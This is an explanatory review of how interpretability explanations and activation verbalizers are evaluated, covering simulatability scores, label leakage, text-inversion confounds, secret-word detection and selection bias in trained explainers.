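In their 2026 study, Poché and colleagues used one existing classifier for each of six datasets: BIOS, AG News, Emotion, GoEmotions, and the film-review datasets IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. BIOS and GoEmotions have 28 classes each, so the tests used groups of three classes that the classifier often confuses. The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, which are open models with at most 15 billion parameters. None reasoned before answering.

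The team also added two other kinds of explanation. Attributions list the words that most influenced an answer, and rationales are reasons written by a language model. All the prompts give the task and the names of the classes, and differ as follows:

| Prompt | Concepts for each class | 20 examples with answers | Explanation of each example | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare baseline | no | no | none | – |
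| Baseline with examples | no | yes | none | – |
| Concepts only | yes | no | none | bare baseline |
| Concepts and examples | yes | yes | none | baseline with examples |
| Full concepts | yes | yes | concepts | baseline with examples |
| Attributions | no | yes | influential words | baseline with examples |
| Rationales | no | yes | written reason | baseline with examples |

### A score above 0.7 with no explanation

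In the bare baseline, the only information the simulator gets about the classifier is its list of possible classes. The simulator still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

This is more surprising than it looks. Let $a$ be the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and $b$ the share of its errors. Because half of the texts are errors,

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\,a+\tfrac12\,b$$

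A simulator that always gives the true answer has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator needs a $b$ of at least 0.4 even if it matches every correct answer, so it must make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts the classifier gets wrong.

Nothing in the prompt describes those mistakes, so the same texts probably mislead both models. A surgeon's biography that mentions only a hospital and a medical degree may look like a physician's to any reader. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the dataset, where both models are right and the label is wrong. The study doesn't separate these possibilities, but in either case the simulator is classifying the text for itself.

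On IMDB, the simulators were better at the task than the classifier. With the bare baseline, all four simulators gave the true answer on more than 90% of the reviews. Across all the prompts, they agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, about as often as the true labels did. They were classifying for themselves here too, but they rarely made the classifier's mistakes. A raw score therefore depends heavily on how similar the two models' errors are, and a score of 0.7 can be no better evidence about an explanation than a score of 0.5.

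Unlike the explanation-free rules that exploit marks and positions, the simulator in this baseline reads the text, so no change to the test's layout would remove its advantage.

### How little the explanations added

With Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, concept explanations generally raised the score by only one to three percentage points over the matching baseline. Attributions raised it significantly only with Qwen, and rationales did not raise it significantly with any of the three.

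Llama showed the opposite pattern, with its average score falling for every kind of explanation, and four of the five drops were statistically significant. It was also the weakest simulator, and Poché and colleagues suggest its results could be dismissed as a failure of that model. They may be right, but a researcher who had tested only Llama would have concluded that explanations hurt performance.

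The simulators' individual answers didn't change much either. On average, any two prompts produced the same answer on 77% to 90% of the texts. This doesn't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. On a two-class dataset, every changed answer adds or removes a match, so an explanation that changes 15% of the answers and raises the score by two points has added 8.5 points of matches and removed 6.5. Some of those changes could be random, but an explanation can also influence many answers in both directions and raise the score only slightly.

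Two concept lists show how insensitive the score was. On the BIOS group of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an SAE's first concept for "dentist" had the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and counted in favour of that class. The first concept from singular value decomposition (SVD), one of the older methods, was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against "dentist" and in favour of "physician". SVD gave no concept for "surgeon". Averaged over the three concept prompts, both methods scored 0.712.

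A reader would surely prefer the SAE's list, but the simulator can already link dentists to teeth without it. To predict this classifier's errors, the simulator would need information specific to the classifier, such as a tendency to label anyone with a hospital address a physician. Neither list contains any. The tie could therefore mean either that the simulator failed to use helpful information or that the lists contained little of it.

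Poché and colleagues favour what they call the shortcut hypothesis, that the simulator relies mainly on its knowledge of the task and the explanation changes its answers only slightly. They argue that three kinds of explanation are unlikely to have failed independently, though they can't rule it out. Another possibility is that all three lack information about the classifier's errors. A better test would use a classifier with a known quirk and an explanation that names it. If the simulator still didn't predict the quirk, the simulator would be at fault.

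The results on GoEmotions give the hypothesis some support. Its classes are harder to tell apart (one group consists of anger, annoyance and neutral), and the classifier's F1 on the dataset is only 0.541. The simulators did worse here without explanations, and this is where explanations helped most clearly. We'd expect this if simulators rely on explanations when they can't easily do the task themselves. But this is one dataset, and a lower baseline leaves more room for improvement whatever the cause.

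Scores generally went down when the prompt told Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed. This change was meant to test whether the original prompt was at fault, because that prompt asks the simulator to classify the text and doesn't mention imitating another model.

### Hiding the names of the classes

Signs of this shortcut had already appeared in 2025, when Poché and colleagues found no difference between prompts with and without explanations if GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names. They therefore added a version of the test that replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The simulator might still recognise a surgeon, but it would have to learn from the examples and explanations which label to give.

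Explanations helped much more in this version, which also accounts for most of the difference between good and bad methods of finding concepts. In 2025, non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, followed by SAEs and independent component analysis, while SVD and principal component analysis ranked below giving no explanation. The replication, which had to use a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation, found broadly the same order.

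In this version, however, an explanation can help by revealing the hidden names. To test this, Poché and colleagues added a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class, so "surgeon" is explained as "surgeon". In the ordinary version this is useless, and it changed Qwen's score by an insignificant 0.002 compared with no explanation.

With the names hidden, the same explanation tells the simulator that Class_0 means "surgeon". The simulator can then classify the biography itself and translate its answer. Classes-as-concepts came first in this version and beat every real method:

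| Compared with | Lead of classes-as-concepts, names hidden |
|---|---|
| SAE concepts | 0.022 |
| No explanation | 0.138 |

This is label leakage, where the explanation raises the score by revealing the answer, or here the key to it, without describing the model. Any classifier for these professions would get the same explanation, even one that made different mistakes.

The two leads come from the same trials, so the SAE concepts must have beaten no explanation by 0.116. It's hard to say how much of that is also leakage. The SAE's list for "dentist" includes "Dentistry", which reveals the class almost as clearly as its name. An example prompt in the 2025 paper has a concept with the words "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel", which would do the same for the attorney class. SVD's "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" reveals much less about dentists. Some methods could therefore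 rank higher partly because they produce words closer to the class names.

The hidden-name test rewards explanations for supplying a fact that its designers removed, even though people who use a classifier nearly always know what its classes are called. For a reader who didn't know what Class_0 was, learning that it depends on a concept about teeth would be informative, and it would be true of the classifier.

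These results also count against the idea that simulators never use explanations, because a lead of 0.138 is impossible unless the simulator uses the concept list. Qwen, at least, could use an explanation when the task required one, which makes it more likely that the explanations in the ordinary version added little to the information it already had.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Researchers had recognised both problems well before ConSim. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer a question and then explain the answer in a sentence. A simulator can predict the answer regardless of the explanation's quality, either by guessing it from the question or because the explanation repeats it.

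Their score, LAS, deals with these separately. For each item $i$, the simulator predicts the model's answer three times: from the question $x_i$ and the explanation $e_i$, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. Write $c_i(x,e)$, $c_i(x)$ and $c_i(e)$ for the results, each 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it's wrong. An item counts as leaking if $c_i(e)=1$, meaning that the explanation is enough without the question. The score is then

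$$\mathrm{LAS}_{k}=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,c_i(e)=k}\big(c_i(x,e)-c_i(x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12\,(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of leaking items and $n_0$ the number of others. Subtracting $c_i(x)$ removes what the simulator could guess for itself. Averaging the two groups equally prevents a large number of leaking explanations from dominating the result.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. On these, the simulator is right 60 times from the question alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 0.33. On the other ten, it is right six times without the explanation and four times with it, a loss of 0.20. Raw accuracy rises from 66% to 94%, but LAS, the average of 0.33 and −0.20, is only about 0.07 because the non-leaking explanations lowered accuracy.

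The adjustment made a large difference on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. For a system that chose an answer and then explained it, the simulator predicted 92.3% of the answers with the system's explanations, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. But the system's LAS was −1.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a defect in itself. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA and 97% of those for a second dataset leaked the answer. A good reason for an answer usually makes the answer obvious. But the high rates create a statistical problem, because if 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score.

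Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations didn't correlate well with LAS, and the best predictor of those ratings was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so human ratings can't replace the adjustment for leakage. When the researchers acted as simulators on 600 items, they found 87 leaks that the automatic test had missed.

LAS would correct the first fault in ConSim, since it subtracts the simulator's score without an explanation. As defined, however, it wouldn't catch classes-as-concepts, because it tests whether an explanation leaks the answer to a particular item, and these explanations leak the meaning of the labels instead. A simulator told that Class_0 means "surgeon" still has to read a new biography to classify it. With the explanation alone, it would do little better than guessing, so LAS would count the whole improvement as genuine.

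### Scoring the gain over a run without explanations

Several studies from 2026 keep the subtraction but drop the separate test for leakage. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions about people described in a few facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. A predictor then guessed the model's decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. They divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

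$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the normalised gain (NSG) is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, so the explanation has corrected the equivalent of 30% of the errors. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%. They raised accuracy by only 4 to 11 percentage points, because predictors were already fairly accurate without them.

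The division helps when the baseline is high. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that a plain difference can be close to zero only because the predictor was already right most of the time. But dividing by a small number magnifies noise, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge.

A gain over the baseline still doesn't show that the explanation describes the particular model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting an explanation from a different model that had made the same decision. Self-explanations did better in all five model families, which they take as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack, but the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Across the five families, borrowed explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the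 gain. The models may reason so similarly that one model's explanation also fits another, or most of the gain may come from general information about the task.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a larger difference on questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers to other questions by 24.0 points, and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama.

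The baseline mattered most in a test of interpretability tools by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected odd behaviours from real conversations and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to judge whether such edits would change the behaviour. It could consult one of three tools, including SAE features with written labels. (The other two were verbalizers, which can also draw on knowledge of their own.)

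None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was with the transcript alone, and two other strong predictors gave similar results. Without the transcript-only baseline, every correct prediction made with SAE labels might have been credited to the labels. The tools' outputs, including the labels, changed some of Opus's answers, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. The test is narrow because it measures only how well a predictor can tell what prompt edits will do, and all three tools had been useful for finding behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

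### Which remedies fix which fault

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations, and most of them address only one of the two faults:

| Recommendation | Simulator does the task itself | Explanation reveals hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Use more of the classifier's errors | reduces the benefit | no effect |
| Use new or difficult tasks | reduces the benefit | makes hiding names less necessary |
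| Add a baseline that leaks the labels | no effect | exposes the fault |
| Use several simulators, preferably strong ones | shows whether results depend on the simulator | little effect |
| Use more random seeds and report effect sizes | shows how small the gain is | little effect |

Including more texts that the classifier gets wrong can't solve the first problem alone. ConSim already used a set of texts in which half were misclassified, and simulators still scored above 0.7 with no explanation. On a two-class task, raising the share of errors much further would create a new shortcut. If the classifier were wrong on 80% of the texts, a simulator that noticed this could score 0.8 by always giving the opposite of the true answer.

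The preference for stronger simulators is also debatable. Stronger simulators should be better at using an explanation, but they are also better at the task, so they need the explanation less. The 2026 replication can't show which effect is larger because it tested only small models without reasoning, on datasets they had probably seen in training. The results with Opus at least show that a strong predictor doesn't guarantee a gain.

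New and difficult tasks are probably the most useful of the five, because the simulator lacks the knowledge it needs to take the first shortcut. They are also the hardest to supply, since a task that is new to one generation of models may be in the next generation's training data.

Swapping explanations between models, as Mayne and colleagues did, could expose both faults in ConSim. A researcher could train two classifiers that predict the same professions but make different mistakes, then have the simulator predict one classifier's outputs using the other's explanation. This is stricter than the usual shuffled-explanation control, because the swapped explanation still fits the task. If the score stays the same, the explanation has conveyed nothing specific to the classifier. Classes-as-concepts would fail this test, because its explanation is identical for both classifiers.

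## Activation descriptions that repeat the input or the describer's knowledge

A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. It reads whole activation vectors (4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B), so researchers don't have to find and label features first. But a verbalizer can give a correct answer without revealing anything about the model being described. It may recover the input text from the activations and repeat it, or it may answer from its own knowledge, as ConSim's simulators did when they classified the texts for themselves. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests for both.

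### How a verbalizer reads activations

The simpler of the two methods they examined, *Patchscopes* (2024), needs no training. To find out which currency a model associates with a text, it works like this:

1. Run the subject model on the text, for example "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and save the last token's activation from one layer.
2. Run the verbalizer, usually a copy of the same model, on a second prompt, such as "The official currency of x".
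3. At a chosen layer, overwrite the activation of "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the verbalizer continue the text.

If the saved activation represents New Zealand, the verbalizer should continue as though "x" were New Zealand.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced latent interpretation tuning (LIT) in 2024, along with a dataset called LatentQA. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the activations come from the subject model while it processes a "control prompt", which gives the model an attribute such as a persona. Another language model writes the control prompts, questions and answers. LIT inserts the activations of every token in the text, while Patchscopes inserts those of only one token.

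Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through ordinary access, such as prompting. Their experiments use a looser standard. They taught the subject model new facts and checked whether the verbalizer could report them, but prompting the subject model would also have revealed most of those facts. In practice, they tested whether a description contained information from outside both the input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge.

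### Six tasks that need no activations

Earlier studies had evaluated both methods on recalling facts: a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product, and the constellation that contains a star. Li and colleagues added a text-only baseline. They gave the same model the input text and the question, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the averages over the six tasks:

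| Model in both roles | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The averages don't show some differences between tasks. On Llama, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and sports (0.84 against 0.76), but significantly worse on the origins of foods (0.45 against 0.58). LIT may have done better on the first two partly because its training teaches it to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before answering.

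The Patchscopes scores are less reliable. When the researchers repeated the Llama runs one after another instead of in parallel on separate GPUs, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Even the higher figure is well below the baseline.

LIT tied with the baseline, so a reader who had only the text would do just as well on these tasks. The tie doesn't show whether LIT used or ignored the subject model's internal state. High scores on these tasks were therefore never good evidence that verbalizers reveal what a model knows.

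### Recovering the input text

A verbalizer can answer from the input text only if the activations still contain that text. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from layer 15 activations.

Reconstructions from the activations of all tokens were almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. With only the last token's activation, the best inverter scored 13 but often preserved the structure of the sentence. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

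They then had an ordinary Llama answer the six sets of questions from the reconstructed text. Working from all tokens, it averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LIT on the same layer. Working from a single token, it averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 for Patchscopes limited to one source layer and one target layer. (The paper says that inversion always won this comparison, but its tables show LIT ahead on athletes' positions and sports.)

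The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain most of the scores. LIT could plausibly be relying on inversion, though the experiment can't show that it does.

Researchers now call this confound text inversion, and it affects newer verbalizers too. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained LIT-style verbalizers on about a million examples from a wider range of tasks. About 600,000 of those examples require the oracle to predict the words before or after the given activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to this training. A blog post with a similar title, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives an example. Suppose a model is solving a problem that mentions modular arithmetic, and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic.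 The oracle may have recovered only the topic, which anyone could get by reading the nearby text.

### Facts that only the subject model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and taught the facts about them only to the subject model. Each person has a name and six attributes: country of origin and favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the subject model on all 36,000 texts. They made three versions of the dataset:

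- **Original:** the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- **Shuffled:** the same attributes, reassigned at random. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Fantasy:** the names and attributes are both made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

The subject model then read "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x". These are the scores for Llama:

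| Facts | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original | LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
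| Shuffled | LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original facts, LIT named twice as many countries correctly as the text-only baseline, but its score fell to 0.03 when the facts no longer fitted the names. For Ministral, LIT's country score fell even more sharply, from 1.00 to 0.01. Beating a text-only baseline is therefore not enough by itself to show privileged information, because a verbalizer can be better than the baseline at stating a stereotype in 20 tokens.

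LIT's wrong answers are more informative than its low score. Li and colleagues compared its answers for each subject model with both sets of facts. These are the results for country:

| Subject model learned | LIT's answers match original facts | LIT's answers match shuffled facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.94 | 0.03 |

LIT's answers gave the countries that people's names suggest, even though the subject model had been trained on 500 texts about each person that named a different country. If the answers had reflected what the subject model learned, most of the matches in the second row would have been with the shuffled facts.

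Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was using its own knowledge. That is the most natural reading, but the subject model may also have contributed. It was fine-tuned from an ordinary Llama that already associated Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, and the association may have remained in its activations. LIT clearly failed to report the new facts, but some of its answers could accurately describe stereotypes the subject model retained from before fine-tuning.

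Stereotypes can't help with the fantasy facts, and both methods scored zero on these for every attribute. The subject model had learned the facts reasonably well, recalling between 50% and 92% of them when prompted directly, depending on the attribute.

Patchscopes seems to do better than LIT on the shuffled sports and board games, but it also gets more attempts. The test inserts each activation into all 32 layers of the verbalizer in turn and counts the question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contains the answer. If each output had an independent chance $p$ of naming the right game, the chance of at least one success would be

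$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

When $p$ is 1%, this is already 0.28. As a check, Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without any activations. It scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, close to Patchscopes' scores of 0.24 and 0.27.

### Teaching the verbalizer the same facts

Would a verbalizer do better if it had also learned about the fantasy world? Li and colleagues built a larger version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained the verbalizer on 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40, with a subject model that had learned about all 200. In a second run, they kept this verbalizer but replaced the subject model with an ordinary Llama that had never encountered the fantasy world. The averages over the six attributes are:

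| Subject model | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the fantasy facts | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary Llama | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Teaching the verbalizer the fantasy facts raised the scores from zero, but the scores were no higher when the subject model had also learned the facts. An ordinary Llama's activations don't contain these facts, so every correct answer in the second row must have come from the verbalizer, by recall or by luck.

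The two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the second run used names that the verbalizer had learned. Guessing also accounts for part of the scores in both rows, since a random guess among ten possible answers is right a tenth of the time and Patchscopes again gets 32 attempts.

The question can also influence the answer. Li and colleagues reworded some prompts to include a false hint. When a prompt about the New Zealand coin stated that the currency must be the shekel, LIT's output was "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." When the hint was more tentative, the output corrected the mistake. Even harmless rewording lowered LIT's accuracy by an average of 0.044.

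### Why using the same model in both roles hides the problem

Most verbalizer studies use copies of one model as subject and verbalizer. This makes the activations easier to read, since both copies represent information in the same way. But the copies also share nearly all their knowledge, so a correct answer, and many wrong ones, could come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the subject model's activations. For example, if both copies would wrongly call a player a goalkeeper, the verbalizer can report the subject model's mistake without reading the activations. A description that matches the subject model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the verbalizer read the activations, unless the two models would have answered differently.

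The copies also share their computations, so inserting a late-layer activation into the same layer of a copy largely lets the copy finish what the subject model was doing. Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they reversed the task. The subject model, trained on the shuffled facts, read a list of someone's attributes that ended with "Their name is". When a verbalizer trained on the original facts received activations from the last layers, it produced part of the correct name in up to 14% of cases, but never the full name. The subject model was about to write a first name, and the copy wrote it instead. Older tools that translate an activation directly into a predicted next word could have shown the same thing.

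A verbalizer from a different model family would make it easier to tell whose knowledge a description contains. Li and colleagues tried this with Ministral reading Llama's activations, but LIT scored only 0.00 to 0.20 on the six fact tasks, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama read its own. They acknowledge that inadequate training may explain the low scores, so the result provides little evidence about privileged information.

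Later studies enabled one model to read another's activations by adding an adapter. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), the adapter converts an activation into 64 artificial tokens that the other model can read. Training starts with reconstructing text from activations and then moves to question answering.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, also separate reading from answering. One model writes out the text that an activation seems to encode, without seeing any question, and a second model answers questions using only that text. A person can then check whether a wrong date was already in the written text or appeared only in the answer. Reading Llama's activations, a small Qwen model reached an overall score of 0.62 with this method, compared with 0.48 for a LatentQA-trained copy of Llama. The questions were about the input text, so text inversion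 was the goal. The result shows that one model can read another's activations, but not whether the reader can report facts absent from the input text. The first model can still invent details, although they are easier to spot.

Li and colleagues suggest a more direct test using inputs that the verbalizer and the subject model answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the subject model's answer when it receives the activations, its own knowledge can't explain the change.

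### The proponents' reply

Karvonen and colleagues responded by building a 100-person version of the shuffled dataset and testing their activation oracles on it. Oracles built from open models named about 14% of the attributes correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the choice of training data had no detectable effect on its score. These scores are low but above zero, even though the attributes appeared nowhere in the input text.

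They also question whether the activations contained the facts. Their subject models answered over 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%. They suggest that such brittle knowledge may not be robustly represented in the activations. A simple classifier trained on activations in Li and colleagues' fantasy experiment also got only about 25% right.

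This objection is serious because a model can store a fact in its weights without retrieving it at every mention of a name, and processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require retrieving a favourite drink. A verbalizer can't report something that isn't in the activation. However, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the subject models themselves. If this difference is real, at least some of the information must have been available.

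*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that, after fine-tuning on a particular concept, can no longer name that concept in another model's activations. An oracle without this fine-tuning still can, and a simple classifier can still detect the concept inside the failing oracle. This is another reason not to treat a failed answer as proof that the information is missing. It also shows that giving a verbalizer the same knowledge as the subject model doesn't always help, and may stop it from naming concepts it could otherwise name.

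### Secret words that aren't in the text

The best evidence that verbalizers can report more than the text contains comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 such versions of Google's Gemma, each fine-tuned by other researchers on a different word, such as "gold" or "moon". The oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An oracle that relied only on the prompts and its own knowledge could not have told the 20 models apart, so it would have been right at most about 5% of the time.

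In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on four open models that already had verbalizers trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. They made three copies of each model, one concealing the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", and gave the copies identical prompts that contained none of these words. The verbalizers named the word concealed by the copy they were describing at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

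The text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies of a model, so the differences between the descriptions must have come from the activations. Li and colleagues made essentially the same comparison when they switched the subject model from original to shuffled facts, but LIT's answers didn't change to match.

Much of the contrast probably comes from the kind of information involved. A model trained to hint constantly at "moon" is likely to have the moon active in its computations throughout a conversation, especially when the prompt is a request for the secret, whereas a person's favourite board game may never come up. The secret words are also common ones that the verbalizers have seen in training, so the results don't show that a verbalizer could report a word it has never encountered, such as "Zephyrball".

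Even successful verbalizers are hard to use when the answer isn't known in advance. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to improve this with training questions that the oracle can't answer by recovering nearby text. The change reduced vague and invented answers by a modest but significant amount.

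## Explainers trained or selected to raise their score

Most of the labels discussed so far came from explainers that got no feedback from the scorer. When researchers select labels by their scores, or train the explainer on labels that scored well, any error in the score affects which labels they keep or which labels the explainer learns to produce.

### Why the best of 20 labels looks better than it is

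Suppose 20 labels for a feature are equally good, each with a true score of 0.60. Scoring them on a small sample of passages adds a random error to each label's score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher who keeps the highest-scoring label will then keep one whose score is too high by chance.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all 20 are below $x$ standard deviations is $\Phi(x)^{20}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one of them is. This reaches one half at $x=1.82$, so the largest error is as likely as not to exceed 1.82 standard deviations. Its average is slightly higher:

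$$0.05\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\cdot 20\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{19}\,dx\approx 0.05\times 1.87\approx 0.09$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density. The winner will appear to score about 0.69, although it is no better than the others. With 50 labels, the inflation rises to 0.11.

Scoring the winner again on fresh passages removes the inflation. The luck that made it win doesn't carry over, so its new score will average 0.60. This works only if the fresh passages aren't used to choose the winner, because picking the best of 20 on them would inflate the score again.

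Real labels differ in quality, so selection usually finds some real improvement too. If the true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average label is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If the true scores of 20 candidate explanations have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the choice of passages adds noise with the same standard deviation, the top-scoring candidate beats the mean candidate by 0.13 on average on the passages used for selection and by half of that on fresh ones.

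Scoring labels on fresh passages removes only random error, so a scorer that overrates labels with long lists of examples will overrate them on new passages too. Detecting this bias requires a test with people or a held-out scorer, one that had no role in choosing the labels or training the explainer.

### Transluce's neuron descriptions

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used selection and training together. They worked at Transluce, a research organisation, and described all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

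1. Show GPT-4o-mini between 10 and 20 passages that strongly activate a neuron and ask for a description. Repeat this 50 times with varied prompts.
2. Score each description by simulation on 25 other passages, of which 20 activate the neuron strongly and five are random. Keep the best.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the winning descriptions of 2,000 neurons.
4. Have the new explainer write 25 descriptions for every neuron, and again keep the best.

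The reward throughout is the simulation score. For one neuron, five candidate explanations scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the others were vague or wrong. A spread that wide is unlikely to be luck, so selection probably found a much better explanation in this case.

The final descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. Choi and colleagues split their text into training, validation and test parts, which can remove the luck of selection but not any bias in the simulator. In one published pair of descriptions of the same neuron, the automatic one scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74, although both name reinforcement learning as the subject and differ mainly in their examples. The average lead of 0.06 doesn't measure readers' preferences, and Choi and colleagues call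 the two sets qualitatively similar.

The simulator also came out of this process. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama to predict real activations from randomly chosen descriptions, used it to rank descriptions, and then fine-tuned a second simulator on the best ones. This made simulation take little compute and probably made it more accurate. But the simulator also learned which activations tend to accompany this explainer's phrases, whatever those phrases mean to a reader. If the explainer often wrote "technical terms" for neurons that fire on capital letters, the simulator could learn to predict capitals from "technical terms". This is only a possibility, but researchers could test it by scoring the descriptions with a simulator that had never seen them.

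### SAEExplainer

In June 2026, *SAEExplainer* replaced the simulator with the subject model's real activations. The explainer is a version of the subject model that receives a feature's direction and writes a label for it. Training has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels.
2. For each of several thousand new features, sample six labels. Another language model writes four short texts from each label, and the label's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces.
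3. Pair the best label with one that scored at least 15% lower, choosing the closest such rival where possible.
4. Train the explainer to make the better label of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, a method called direct preference optimisation. Then repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved explainer.

The evaluation used 300 unseen features per layer and three measures. Generative accuracy is the share of ten new texts, written from the label, that push the feature above half its recorded maximum. This is close to the training reward, though the prompts for writing the texts were different. The input score is the share of labels for which matching texts activate the feature more than unrelated ones. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, and a judge has to pick the resulting text from three sets, so guessing gets 33%. These are the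 results for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure (%) | Neuronpedia, default labels | Neuronpedia, GPT-5 labels | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 33.9 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Input score | 49.0 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
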